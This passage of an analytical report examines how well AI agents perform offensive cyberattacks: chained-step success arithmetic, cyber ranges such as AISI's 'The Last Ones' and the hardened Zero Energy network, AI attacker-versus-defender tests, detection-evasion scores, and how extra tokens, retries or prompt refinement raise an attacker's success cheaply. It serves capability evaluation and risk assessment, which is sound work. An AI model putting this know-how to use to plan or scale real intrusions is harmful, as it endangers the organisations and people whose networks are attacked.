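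### Attempts to hold security skill down

If security skill depends on targeted training, a developer should be able to limit it while improving everything else. Anthropic tried to do this with Claude Opus 4.7. In its announcement, reproduced in *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*, the company says that during training it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities". It doesn't describe the method or report a measured effect.

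Comparisons with the previous model suggest a modest effect at most. The commentator Zvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, describes the model as similar to Opus 4.6 in security skill but ahead of it overall. Opus 4.7's lower score on ExploitGym could be due to chance or to its habit of stopping early. However, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's models on 12 smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, and Opus 4.7 was the only model besides Mythos Preview to exploit one of them.

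A developer can also filter the training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing collections of exploits, malware source code and descriptions of attackers' methods, and training the model to refuse harmful requests. Based on 50 CTF challenges from Irregular, the developer judged Beam's offensive skill "competent but clearly bounded". Determining whether the filter limited that skill would require a second Beam trained on the unfiltered data.

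A developer could settle much of the question by training twin models in the same way, except that one would get other coding tasks in place of the security tasks, and testing both on the whole range from bug-finding to networks. Opus 4.7 and Beam have no public twins, and Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 differ from Mythos 5 in unknown ways.

### Two checkpoints of Mythos Preview

Security scores can also differ between checkpoints of the same named model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the first checkpoint AISI tested completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of its 32 steps. That checkpoint did not complete "Cooling Tower", a range that imitates an industrial control system. A later checkpoint completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. AISI concludes that notable jumps in capability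 don't always require a new release.

The first completion of "Cooling Tower" supports that conclusion better than the doubled completion rate on "The Last Ones" does. If both checkpoints had the same 45% chance of completing "The Last Ones", their results would still differ by three or more completions out of ten attempts about a quarter of the time. A small gain in reliability would also be enough to double the completion rate, from 96.3% to 98.4% per step if the agent couldn't retry.

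Anthropic hasn't disclosed what it changed in training between the two checkpoints. More RL on security tasks could have caused the improvement, but so could more RL on coding, or a fix that made the model better at using its tools. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations. It also makes it harder to fit a trend to releases, because a data point labelled "Mythos Preview" could be the result from either checkpoint.

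### Does security performance peak at a medium size?

Under both explanations, greater general ability helps, or at least does no harm. Tan, Cui and colleagues (2026) claim in *Condensing Law of Security Information* that beyond a certain model size, greater ability makes models worse at security. They argue that security decisions depend on anomalies, such as a web request with an attack hidden inside. In their account, a large model infers normal data so well that it silently corrects the anomaly before judging it, while a small model leaves the anomaly intact but can't interpret it.

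They write K(N) for what a model with N parameters knows about normal data, and R(N) for the fraction of the security-relevant information that survives in its internal representations. The usable information is

U(N) = K(N) × R(N)

K rises with size and R falls, so Tan and colleagues conjecture that U peaks at some medium size. They acknowledge that the product is an assumption. Even if we accept it, a falling R doesn't guarantee a peak, as these invented numbers show:

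| Model | K | R, falling fast | U | R, falling slowly | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Large | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

The derivation of the peak multiplies a lower bound on K by an upper bound on R, so the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound on U. The proof that R falls also assumes that the model sees only the corrected version of the input, but language models don't generally discard the original text. An agent can also reread a file or run the program, and it is unlikely to overlook a crash.

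The first of the two experiments used Pythia, a family of models of different sizes trained on the same data. It measured the distance between the models' average internal representations of normal and malicious values from web requests. The distance shrank as model size increased in all eight attack conditions. But two groups can have nearby averages and still be easy to tell apart, so this doesn't show that the larger models had lost the information needed to distinguish them. The second experiment compared the sizes of twelve models with their scores on a security-assessment benchmark. Medium-sized models did best, but the models differed in much more than size. One of them, StarCore, beat the others despite being smaller, after fine-tuning on security data in a special format, which suggests that training mattered more than the number of parameters.

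Neither experiment involved an agent carrying out an attack, and the results from agents mostly contradict the claim. Among Qwen3 student models trained on CTF recordings, the larger ones scored higher, and MiMo-V2.6 Pro did much better at exploit development than a smaller model in the same family. A peak could still exist at some larger size, but these scores give no evidence of one.

One exception is *HackWorld* (2025), in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat the newer Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus. The study had six agents attack 36 web applications through screenshots and clicks. With screenshots alone, they solved an average of 3.2% of the challenges, or about one each, so a difference of one or two challenges could change the ranking.

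## How success changes as tests become more realistic

Most of the scores compared so far come from tests of a single skill, on targets that do nothing to stop the agent. An attack on a company's network differs from these tests in several ways, most of which could lower an agent's chance of success.

| | Security puzzle | Real network |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | A few, around one weakness | Many, each of which depends on the ones before |
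| Irrelevant material | Little, since most files matter | Most machines lead nowhere |
| Existence of a weakness | Guaranteed | Unknown |
| Settings | Left open on purpose | Hardened, meaning updated and locked down, to some degree |
| Reaction | None | Staff and software may notice the attack and respond |

Because a real network may have no exploitable weakness, a tester who sees an agent fail there also can't tell whether the agent missed a weakness or there was none to find. An attacker on such a network has to decide when to give up, whereas a contestant who knows that a flag exists can keep looking until time runs out.

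### Why long chains produce sudden jumps

Suppose that an attack takes n steps, that each succeeds independently with probability p, and that the agent gets only one try at each. The whole attack then succeeds with probability

P = pⁿ

If the steps of a task succeed or fail independently, a model that improves from 95% to 99% on single steps improves from 19% to 72% on a chain of 32 steps.

The pattern is easier to see in terms of failures. If q = 1 − p is the failure rate per step and q is small, then

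P ≈ e^(−nq)

so the result depends only on the product nq. Halving the failure rate has almost the same effect as halving the length of the chain.

| Failure rate per step | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% | 0.63% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on one step | 90% | 95% | 97.5% | 98.8% | 99.4% |
| Success on 32 steps | 3% | 19% | 44% | 67% | 82% |
| Success on 64 steps | 0.1% | 4% | 20% | 45% | 67% |

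Each figure for 64 steps is nearly the same as the figure for 32 steps one column to its left. An agent must therefore halve its failure rate per step to complete an attack twice as long about as often. If failure rates halved every six months, for example, agents would reach any given completion rate on an attack twice as long about six months later.

The jump is sudden only by comparison with the single-step score. To go from completing 10% of 32-step chains to completing 90%, a model has to raise its success rate per step from 93.1% to 99.7%. This is a small gain on a single-step test, but it requires halving the failure rate 4.4 times. Raising the single-step score from 10% to 90% takes 3.2 halvings. If the failure rate halves at regular intervals, the chain's score therefore rises no faster than the single-step score did, and most of its rise comes later, when the single-step score has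 almost stopped improving.

Real agents can do better or worse than these assumptions imply. An agent that gets three independent tries at each step, each with an 80% chance of success, completes 99.2% of steps and 77% of 32-step chains. With one try per step, it would complete fewer than one chain in a thousand. But retries help only if a failure leaves the agent able to try again and the next try is different, so they don't help an agent that lacks the idea a step requires.

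Steps also differ in difficulty. If 31 steps always succeed and one succeeds in 30% of runs, the agent finishes 30% of its runs, but the formula predicts 49% from the average success rate of 97.8% per step. A similar bottleneck appeared when Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 for an hour against an undefended network of 30 machines. The model captured 20 of the 30 flags but never found the one service that led into the database network, so it missed all ten flags there.

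### RangeFactory: varying depth and surroundings separately

Hand-built ranges are few and differ in many ways at once, so comparing them can't show how much each kind of realism matters. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds ranges automatically to vary one feature at a time.

Their system started from 239 working copies of software with publicly known vulnerabilities. An AI agent attacked each copy and recorded the access the attack needed and the access it gave. The system then joined compatible vulnerabilities into chains of three, in which capturing each machine gives access to the next layer of the network. An agent with notes from the earlier attacks then tried to complete each chain. The team kept the 1,148 of 1,840 candidate ranges in which the agent succeeded. These contain 287 different chains, each placed in four networks with about 7, 12, 31 and 50 visible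 machines.

This selection guarantees that every range has a solution, but it also favours chains that a current agent can complete with help. When a stronger model retried 150 of the rejected ranges, it completed 12.

Jiang and colleagues tested four models, giving each one attempt per range, with a limit of one hour and 300 turns. In the main runs, they told the agent which services to attack, which known vulnerabilities those services had, and any passwords it needed. The fourth column below is a calculation of how often each model would capture all three machines if every machine were as hard as the first.

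| Model | First machine | All three machines | All three, if each were as hard as the first | Average success on each later machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 73.8% | 55.7% | 40% | 87% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 41.2% | 25% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | 36.2% | 19% | 79% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3% | 23.5% | 9% | 73% |

Depending on the model, 24.5% to 47.0% of the runs that captured the first machine failed to capture all three. Jiang and colleagues call this a gap in sustaining an attack. The gap is smaller than it would be if models captured each later machine at the same rate as the first, because every model did better on the later machines, even though less of the hour remained.

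A likely reason is that runs differ from one another. The team counted refusals and early stops as failures, and a model that has captured one machine has at least shown in that run that it will attempt the task and can use the tools. The higher success rate after the first machine matters more in longer chains. If Kimi K3 kept its 87% success rate on every further machine, it would complete a chain of ten in 21% of runs, compared with 5% if its success rate on the first machine applied throughout. The 21% is only an illustration, because Jiang and colleagues tested no chain longer than three.

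*AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open benchmark with eight company-like ranges and 156 internal machines, could provide a second check. It tests breaking into web applications separately from what an attacker does afterwards.

RangeFactory shows the effect of irrelevant machines across four networks. It also varies how much the agent knows, from full information in the main runs to only an entry address and a goal. The two "odds" columns show how many times lower the odds of success were in the harder condition.

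| Model | Told the targets | Told only the entry and goal | Odds divided by | 7 machines | 50 machines | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 55.7% | 15.4% | 6.9 | 60.8% | 50.2% | 1.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 41.2% | 10.8% | 5.8 | 46.1% | 36.0% | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36.2% | 8.1% | 6.4 | 40.9% | 30.6% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 23.5% | 4.5% | 6.5 | 29.0% | 19.2% | 1.7 |

Having to find the weaknesses lowered the agents' scores far more than having to ignore other machines. Adding a map of the network recovered little of the loss, raising Kimi K3's score only from 15.4% to 20.1%. Knowing the targets may help partly because models have read about these public vulnerabilities in training and can recall an attack from the name alone, which they couldn't do for an unknown vulnerability.

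Larger networks mainly made runs longer. From the smallest networks to the largest, the median number of tool calls rose by 51% to 74% and the median running time by 71% to 84%. On the largest networks, the median run took 60 minutes for GLM-5.2 and 64 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at or just past the nominal one-hour limit, so around half or more of their runs must have lasted until time ran out. Some of the 10-point loss in success is therefore probably due to the time limit, and a longer limit might recover it.

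### AISI's ranges

AISI's ranges are fewer, but they include the hardest that any model is known to have completed.

"The Last Ones", the 32-step corporate network, was an early one. Its steps are far from equal. According to *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's first study of the range, the best single run up to February 2026 completed 22 steps. Those steps represent about 6 of the 14 hours that AISI estimated a human expert would need for the whole attack. The first 22 steps would thus take a person about 16 minutes each, and the last ten about 48. (AISI later raised its estimate for the whole range to 20 hours.)

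This may explain why agents got far into the range well before they could finish it. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps. If every step were equally hard and retries weren't possible, an agent with that average would finish about 22% of its runs, but Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten. Under those assumptions, that would happen about 9% of the time, so it is only mild evidence against equal difficulty, though it is consistent with the human times. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later did too, as *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports.

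The network in "The Last Ones" is small and weakly defended. AISI notes that it has no active defenders or defensive tools, and that an agent faces no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI therefore limited its conclusion to small, vulnerable company networks where an attacker already has access.

"Cooling Tower", the industrial control range, has seven steps but proved harder than "The Last Ones". The most recent models in AISI's first study completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of them. The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview that AISI tested got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems, so its failure isn't evidence that it can't attack industrial equipment. The later checkpoint completed 30% of its attempts on "Cooling Tower" and 60% on "The Last Ones". If the steps within each range are equally hard and a failed step ends the attempt, those results imply failure rates per step of 16%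 and 1.6%. Designers decide what counts as one step, so the number of steps is a poor guide to a range's difficulty.

Both of these ranges contain a route that their designers planted. Since April 2026, AISI has built a series of harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, described in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), has stronger security controls and no planted route.

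The Zero Energy range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separately managed Windows networks, for office work, administration and research. Their protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that watches each machine for malicious activity. The security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the NCSC helped review its design. The agent starts with access to a networked machine but has no account on any of the three networks. It must obtain the scrambled password of the research network's main administrator, which gives control of that network's Windows machines.

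| Model | Runs that finished | Successes | Median time to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | All | 0 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 11 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 | 12 | 15.4 hours |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The range had taken five months to design, build and secure. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said he had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

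GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 74% to 100%. Every run attacked the same network, Zero Energy, so the results show that the model can break into that network reliably but give much less evidence about what share of hardened networks it could break into.

The jump from failing every run to succeeding in every run fits a bottleneck better than a gradual gain in reliability. With no planted route, an agent has to work out how to get past each protection, and a model that can't get past a crucial one fails every run. AISI reports that the two Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in any earlier range. Their success also shows that there was a way in that the older GPT-5.6 Sol didn't find.

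Several conditions made the test easier than an attack on a comparable real company:

- AISI disabled the models' safeguards, which might otherwise have made them refuse.
- No human or AI responded to alerts. The protective software on each machine worked automatically.
- AISI switched off a Windows feature that isolates stored credentials, because it worked badly on the range's virtual machines.
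- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A configuration error in the range's router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines facing outwards.

The router error mainly affects the chain arithmetic, because it removed part of the chain. It has less effect on the comparison between models if GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same router. In other ways, the range may be harder than a real target, because Zero Energy has no employees to deceive and none of the forgotten old systems that most companies accumulate. Its lack of cloud services could help or hinder an attacker.

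Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in September and found that the model could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". AISI's result doesn't necessarily contradict this. The two organisations may mean different things by "hardened", and the router error and a median of more than 42 hours per success may explain why the results differ. But it is no longer safe to assume from the September finding that hardening will stop this model.

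### Active defenders

Zero Energy does not include a defender who responds to attacks. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested the effect of such a defender by running an attacking agent and a defending agent in the same network. The defender could change firewall rules, stop suspicious programs, replace passwords and isolate machines. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, was the attacker in every test with a defender.

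The first tests used two simpler networks and one-hour sessions. The paper's introduction gives a 100% capture rate for both networks when undefended, but its detailed results show 6 of 6 flags captured on the smaller network and 20 of 30 on the larger.

| Defence | Network of 6 machines | Network of 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 flags | 20 of 30 flags |
| One agent guarding one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30, depending on the machine |
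| A separate agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent controlling all machines | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

Guarding a single machine did little, because the attacker went through an identical unguarded one. The complete successes are less impressive than they look because, on the larger network, the defenders set every machine's firewall to block all traffic. This made the servers unreachable for everyone, which at a real company would include customers. A fair test would also score the defender on whether normal services keep working.

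The second set of tests was more complex. It used two exercises of the kind that military and company teams train on, and the defender started half an hour before the attacker. On a network modelled on organisations that run critical infrastructure, the attacker captured all 16 machines when nobody defended them and none when Opus 4.6 did. On an ordinary company network, Opus 4.6 slowed the attacker threefold and reduced the number of captured machines by 45%. A smaller defending model, alias2-mini, also protected the critical infrastructure network, where existing hardening helped it. On the company network, it noticed the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 did, but it failed to replace stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker captured 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

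So defence can matter a great deal, but how much depends on the network and on what the defender does after detecting an attack. Two exercises and one attacking model are too few to estimate an average effect. The defender also had advantages that many real security teams lack, including complete documentation of the network and administrator access to every machine. The researchers also have a stake in the result, because some work at Alias Robotics, which shares its name with the smaller defending model, and others work at CYBER RANGES, which supplied the two exercises.

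Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that tests with AI defenders will stay difficult as models improve, because attackers and defenders benefit from the same advances. Their own results give reason to doubt this. On the simpler networks, alias2-mini captured no flags as an attacker but defended as well as Opus 4.6. Attack and defence evidently don't require the same level of ability, so an advance in models could help one side much more than the other.

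### Live networks

The ARTEMIS study of December 2025 is the best comparison of AI agents with security professionals on a network in daily use. According to a brief summary by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, a team of AI agents tested a university network of 8,000 machines for weaknesses and outperformed nine of the ten human participants.

That network is 160 times the size of RangeFactory's largest, but weaknesses can be easier to find in a larger live network. Additional machines are distractions in a range built around one chain, whereas each machine in a real network may have a weakness of its own, and a penetration tester (someone whom the owner permits to attack a system to find its weaknesses) can usually report any of them. If one machine in a thousand has a serious flaw, a network of 50 machines has about a 5% chance of containing at least one such machine, while a network of 8,000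 almost certainly does. An agent benefits from this more than a person does because it can check thousands of machines without tiring.

Realism can therefore make an agent's task easier as well as harder. The comparison doesn't show that agents could have taken over the university's network against determined defenders, because finding weaknesses with the owner's permission is a different task from chaining them together unnoticed. But the agents ran on 2025 models, and current ones would probably do better.

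A newer test by the consultancy Booz Allen covers more models. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only Claude Mythos completed a break-in to a live network, until a cheap harness closed the gap between it and the other models. This suggests the original harness had limited at least some of them.

Booz Allen's *the offensive frontier ai as the attacker* scores models using network traffic, machine logs and intrusion alerts instead of the models' own accounts, which guards against false claims of success. But "live" may mean only that the machines were running, not that an organisation depended on them. If so, the test is closer to AISI's ranges than to the ARTEMIS study.

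### A fixed loss or a delay?

A more realistic test could lower every model's score by some stable amount, or it could only postpone the date at which models succeed. These sound like rival possibilities, but they can be the same thing. Suppose that the logarithm of a model's odds of success rises steadily with its release date t, and that a step in realism subtracts a fixed amount d:

log( P / (1 − P) ) = a + gt − d

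If a more realistic test lowers the log-odds of success by d, and newer models raise them by g per month, later models make up the loss after d/g months. RangeFactory suggests that d can be fairly stable across models. Hiding the targets lowered success rates by 19 to 40 percentage points, depending on the model, but it divided the odds of success by a similar factor, 5.8 to 6.9, for weak and strong models alike. If the odds doubled every two months, a rate chosen only for illustration, a factor of 6.5 would mean a delay of a little over five months.

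The four models differed in strength but were all tested in the same period, so comparing them gives indirect evidence about change over time. AISI's ranges give a more direct, though cruder, estimate. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to complete "The Last Ones", in April 2026. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, which completed Zero Energy, in September. Hardening the network and leaving out the planted route therefore delayed the first completion by about five months. The true delay could be shorter, because AISI has not yet tested other developers' models on Zero Energy. It could be longer, because the router error made the range easier than its designers intended.

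No such estimate exists for active defenders, and one result suggests that they may be a different kind of obstacle. GPT-6 Astra was much better at breaking in than GPT-5.6 Sol. It succeeded in every run that finished on Zero Energy, where nobody responds to detected intrusions, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none. But GPT-6 Astra was hardly any better at avoiding detection, scoring 52% on Irregular's evasion tests compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

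Defenders can also become more effective over time by using newer models. To find out whether defence only delays attackers, researchers would need to test successive attacking models on the same network, first against an unchanged defender and then against one that improves as fast as the attackers. In both series, the defender would have to keep the network's services running. Nobody appears to have published either series.

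## How success grows with compute spent per attempt

An agent's score also depends on how much computation it is allowed to use during the test. Researchers call this inference compute or test-time compute, and usually measure it in tokens. Raising it doesn't require more training, so anyone who can run the model, including an attacker, can do it.

The token count covers everything the model reads and writes, and the model rereads its context before every step. If the context holds 100,000 tokens on average, a budget of 50 million tokens lasts about 500 steps.

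### Longer attempts and repeated attempts

A user can spend more compute on a task by letting one attempt run longer, which gives the agent time to explore and fix its mistakes, or by starting several attempts and keeping whichever succeeds. Security tasks suit both methods. An agent that tries a password or runs a test input usually sees at once whether it worked, so it can drop a bad idea and try another. Repeated attempts help only if someone can identify the successful one, which is easy when the agent has to capture a flag. Failed attempts also do little harm in a test, because the tester can restart the target.

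Real targets don't always allow repeated attempts. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes environments that an attacker can reset from those that retain the effects of earlier actions. An attacker can study a copy of a program on their own machine as often as they like, but a login page may lock the account after a few wrong passwords. Wei and colleagues therefore allow only one attempt in environments of the second kind, so a pass@10 score is a poor guide to how an agent would perform there.

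How best to divide a token budget between attempts depends on how many tokens an attempt needs to have any chance of success. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed "The Last Ones", the 32-step corporate network, with a budget below 30 million tokens. Ten attempts of 10 million tokens each would therefore all have failed to complete it. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint, with 100 million tokens per attempt, completed it three times in ten. Once attempts are long enough, repeating them is effective. At a 30% success rate, three independent attempts give a 66% chance of at least one success.

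On AISI's shorter, single-skill tasks, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. This is the log-linear law, with tokens as the input. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

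A log-linear law also implies that the highest score and the cheapest success come at different budgets. AISI gives the illustration of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of 5.4 points per doubling. If every attempt uses its whole budget, the average cost of a success is the budget divided by the success rate:

| Tokens per attempt | 2M | 4M | 8M | 16M | 50M |
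|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 5% | 10% | 16% | 21% | 30% |
| Tokens spent per success | 40M | 39M | 51M | 76M | 167M |

If the success rate rises by b with each doubling of compute, the compute used per success is lowest where the success rate equals b / ln 2, or about 1.44b. Here that rate is 7.8%, reached at roughly 3 million tokens per attempt. In AISI and Irregular's data on difficult challenges, compute per success also fell and then rose. But the successes that take little compute come mostly from easy tasks. Someone who needs one particular hard target may have no use for them and must run the long attempt.

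### Matching a newer model with more tokens

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* applied this kind of test to whole attacks, comparing seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on AISI's two early ranges. Performance rose log-linearly with tokens and did not plateau. Increasing tokens from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. At a fixed 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on "The Last Ones" rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, the newest.

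The 59% is apparently a relative gain, because Opus 4.6 averaged about 16 steps with 100 million tokens, which is roughly 9.8 × 1.59. In absolute terms, it gained about six of the 32 steps.

These two results give the slope of Opus 4.6's curve. With N for the number of tokens, the average number of steps is

S(N) = 9.8 + 6.2 log₁₀(N / 10 million)

The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months after Opus 4.6, averaged 22 steps with 100 million tokens. For Opus 4.6 to reach 22, the logarithm must be 12.2 / 6.2 = 1.97, so N is about 930 million tokens, roughly nine times as many as Mythos Preview used. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) lists a cost cap of about $80 for runs on this range, so the larger run would still be affordable, at perhaps $750.

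In general, the older model needs 10^(gap/slope) times its present budget to catch up, where the gap is in steps and the slope is in steps per tenfold increase in budget. The required budget is therefore very sensitive to the slope. GPT-4o was 8.1 steps behind Opus 4.6 at 10 million tokens. If its curve were as steep as Opus 4.6's, it could close the gap with 20 times the tokens. With half the slope, it would need about 400 times (20²). AISI ran GPT-4o only up to 10 million tokens, so its slope at larger budgets is unknown and the finding of no plateau doesn't apply to it there.

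The calculation fails if the older model's curve flattens. Suppose Opus 4.6 can never get past step 20 because it can't solve the next step, however many attempts it makes. Then it wouldn't reach step 22 with 930 million tokens or any larger number. The formula also predicts that Opus 4.6 would complete all 32 steps at about 38 billion tokens, but this assumes the last steps are as easy as the early ones, and they take human experts about three times as long.

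McFadyen and colleagues examined five models on this range, with five runs each. Three were still improving at 100 million tokens, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the later checkpoint of Mythos Preview had levelled off. Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview levelled off at a high score. AISI had found that the earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint was still improving at 100 million tokens.

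McFadyen and colleagues use a strict test for a plateau, calling a curve flat if it rises at the end by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. With five runs on one range, one extra step in one run between 50 and 100 million tokens counts as continued growth. So a curve is flat only if none of the five runs got any further over that interval, and a curve that counts as growing may be nearly flat.

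On harder networks, an older model's results may show no trend to extrapolate. GPT-5.6 Sol failed completely on Zero Energy, so its results can't be used to estimate how many tokens it would need to succeed.

### Why longer tasks need more tokens

AISI also compared the tokens a task needs with the time it takes a skilled person. The data cover 78 of AISI's CTF tasks, attempted by 11 models, and 211 software tasks, attempted by 20 models, from METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI can complete. For each task, AISI took the cheapest success by any model. In both sets the result was a power law,

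N = c H^b

where H is the human time, N is the number of tokens and b is roughly 0.7 to 1.0. Doubling the length of a task therefore multiplies the tokens it needs by 1.6 to 2, and a task ten times as long needs 5 to 10 times as many.

AISI's rule of thumb is steeper than its own fit. It puts a one-minute task at thousands of tokens, an hour-long task at millions and a week's work at billions. A 40-hour week is 2,400 times as long as a minute, so at b = 1 it should take 2,400 times as many tokens, but the rule of thumb implies roughly a million times as many. The fit reaches a billion tokens for a week's work only if a one-minute task already takes about 400,000. AISI estimates that "The Last Ones" would take an expert 20 hours, and the smallest budget that sufficed was about 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per expert hour. At that rate, a week's work would take 60 million.

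The power law helps to explain why scores rise log-linearly. A budget of N tokens is enough for tasks that take a human up to (N/c)^(1/b). Suppose a test has tasks spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from one minute to 12 hours (the length of the longest task in AISI's suite), a span of 9.5 doublings. Each doubling of the budget then covers another 10.5% of the tasks if b = 1, or another 15% if b = 0.7. The score rises linearly with the logarithm of the token budget, provided the model has the skill for those tasks. If most of the tasks took about an hour, the same model's score would rise suddenly and then plateau. The shape of the curve therefore depends partly on the test, and on any test the curve must flatten once the budget covers the longest task.

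The exponent b is less certain than it appears from the fit. The data include only tasks that some model solved within the token budget, so long tasks that need more tokens are missing. This makes long tasks appear to need fewer tokens than they do and biases the estimate of b downward. The human times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used estimates for the rest.

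A similar relation holds in mathematics, with the same weakness. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared the tokens GPT-5.4 generated per correct answer with the times of the five fastest human solvers, and found a power law with an exponent of 0.64. The fit explained 54% of the variation and left out problems the model solved less than half the time.

When the exponent b is below 1, an agent becomes cheaper relative to a human expert as tasks get longer. With b = 0.7, a task ten times as long uses five times as many tokens. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use*, separates rising inference costs due to larger tasks from those due to more compute relative to the cost of a person doing the same task. A large token bill is therefore not evidence that agents are inefficient, since it may come from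 larger tasks.

### Which models and tasks benefit

Newer models gain more from additional tokens. McFadyen and colleagues compared ten models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, on 71 of AISI's CTF tasks with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The rank correlation between a model's release date and how steeply its success rose with tokens was 0.94, where 1 would mean that every newer model had a steeper rise than every older one. Tests with small token budgets therefore understate the abilities of the newest models most.

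Newer models also use fewer output tokens on tasks that older ones can already do. On the 27 tasks that all ten models could solve, the newest needed about 40% as many as the oldest, according to the fitted trend. But AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

Efficiency has improved similarly on real software. Irregular's FrontierCyber gives models objectives on real software and devices with no planted weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra solved more of the challenges than GPT-5.6 Sol, and its successful runs would have cost substantially less at the same price per token. Most of the medium and hard challenges were too difficult for both models.

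Extra tokens help little in some fields. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added 0.3 points, and all six models plateaued within the usual budget. According to AISI, this is because compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, by running code or testing an exploit, and little where feedback is weak or absent.

That is probably right for security, but other results complicate it. Models answered Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, without tools, so they had no means of testing their answers. Their scores still rose by 8.3 points between 64,000 and 5 million tokens without feedback on whether an answer was right, and by 15.5 points with a right-or-wrong signal after each answer. In AISI's security tests the agent was always told whether it had succeeded, so McFadyen and colleagues couldn't measure how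 much of the gain depends on that signal. An attacker gets the signal automatically when the goal is a working break-in, but not when the agent has to judge whether a stolen file is the right one.

McFadyen and colleagues also tested splitting fixed token budgets into ten shorter attempts, but only on tasks outside security. On TerminalBench, where agents work at a command line much as they do in CTF tasks, splitting 10 million tokens this way raised the average success rate from 65.7% to 72.0%. With smaller budgets, one long attempt did better. Newer models generally gained less from the split, and Opus 4.6 did worse with it.

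### What eight GPU-hours buy

Wei and colleagues asked how much an attacker with little money could improve an agent without outside help. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model, on 36 InterCode-CTF tasks. The agent had up to 20 rounds per attempt and solved 58% of the tasks in one attempt. They budgeted 8 hours on an H100, an Nvidia AI chip, to improve this result, costing less than $36.

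| Use of the budget | What 8 GPU-hours cover |
|---|---|
| Repeated attempts of 20 rounds | 33 attempts |
| Repeated attempts of 50 rounds | 5 attempts |
| Prompt refinement | 15 attempts, each with advice the model wrote after the last failure |
| Self-training | Fine-tuning on the model's own successes, then 3 attempts |

Prompt refinement was the best use of compute, raising the success rate by more than 40% relative to the starting point, from about 21 tasks to at least 29. It made fewer than half as many attempts as plain repetition but used what had gone wrong in earlier ones.

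Repetition also helped considerably, with diminishing returns. Wei and colleagues describe its effect with the formula

pass@k ≈ exp(a k^(−b))

where a is negative and b must be positive for success to rise with k. (Their text gives b as negative, apparently a slip.) The one-attempt rate of 58% fixes a at −0.54. If b were 0.3, the formula would give 76% for ten attempts and 83% for 33. If every task had had the same 58% chance, three attempts would already have reached 93%.

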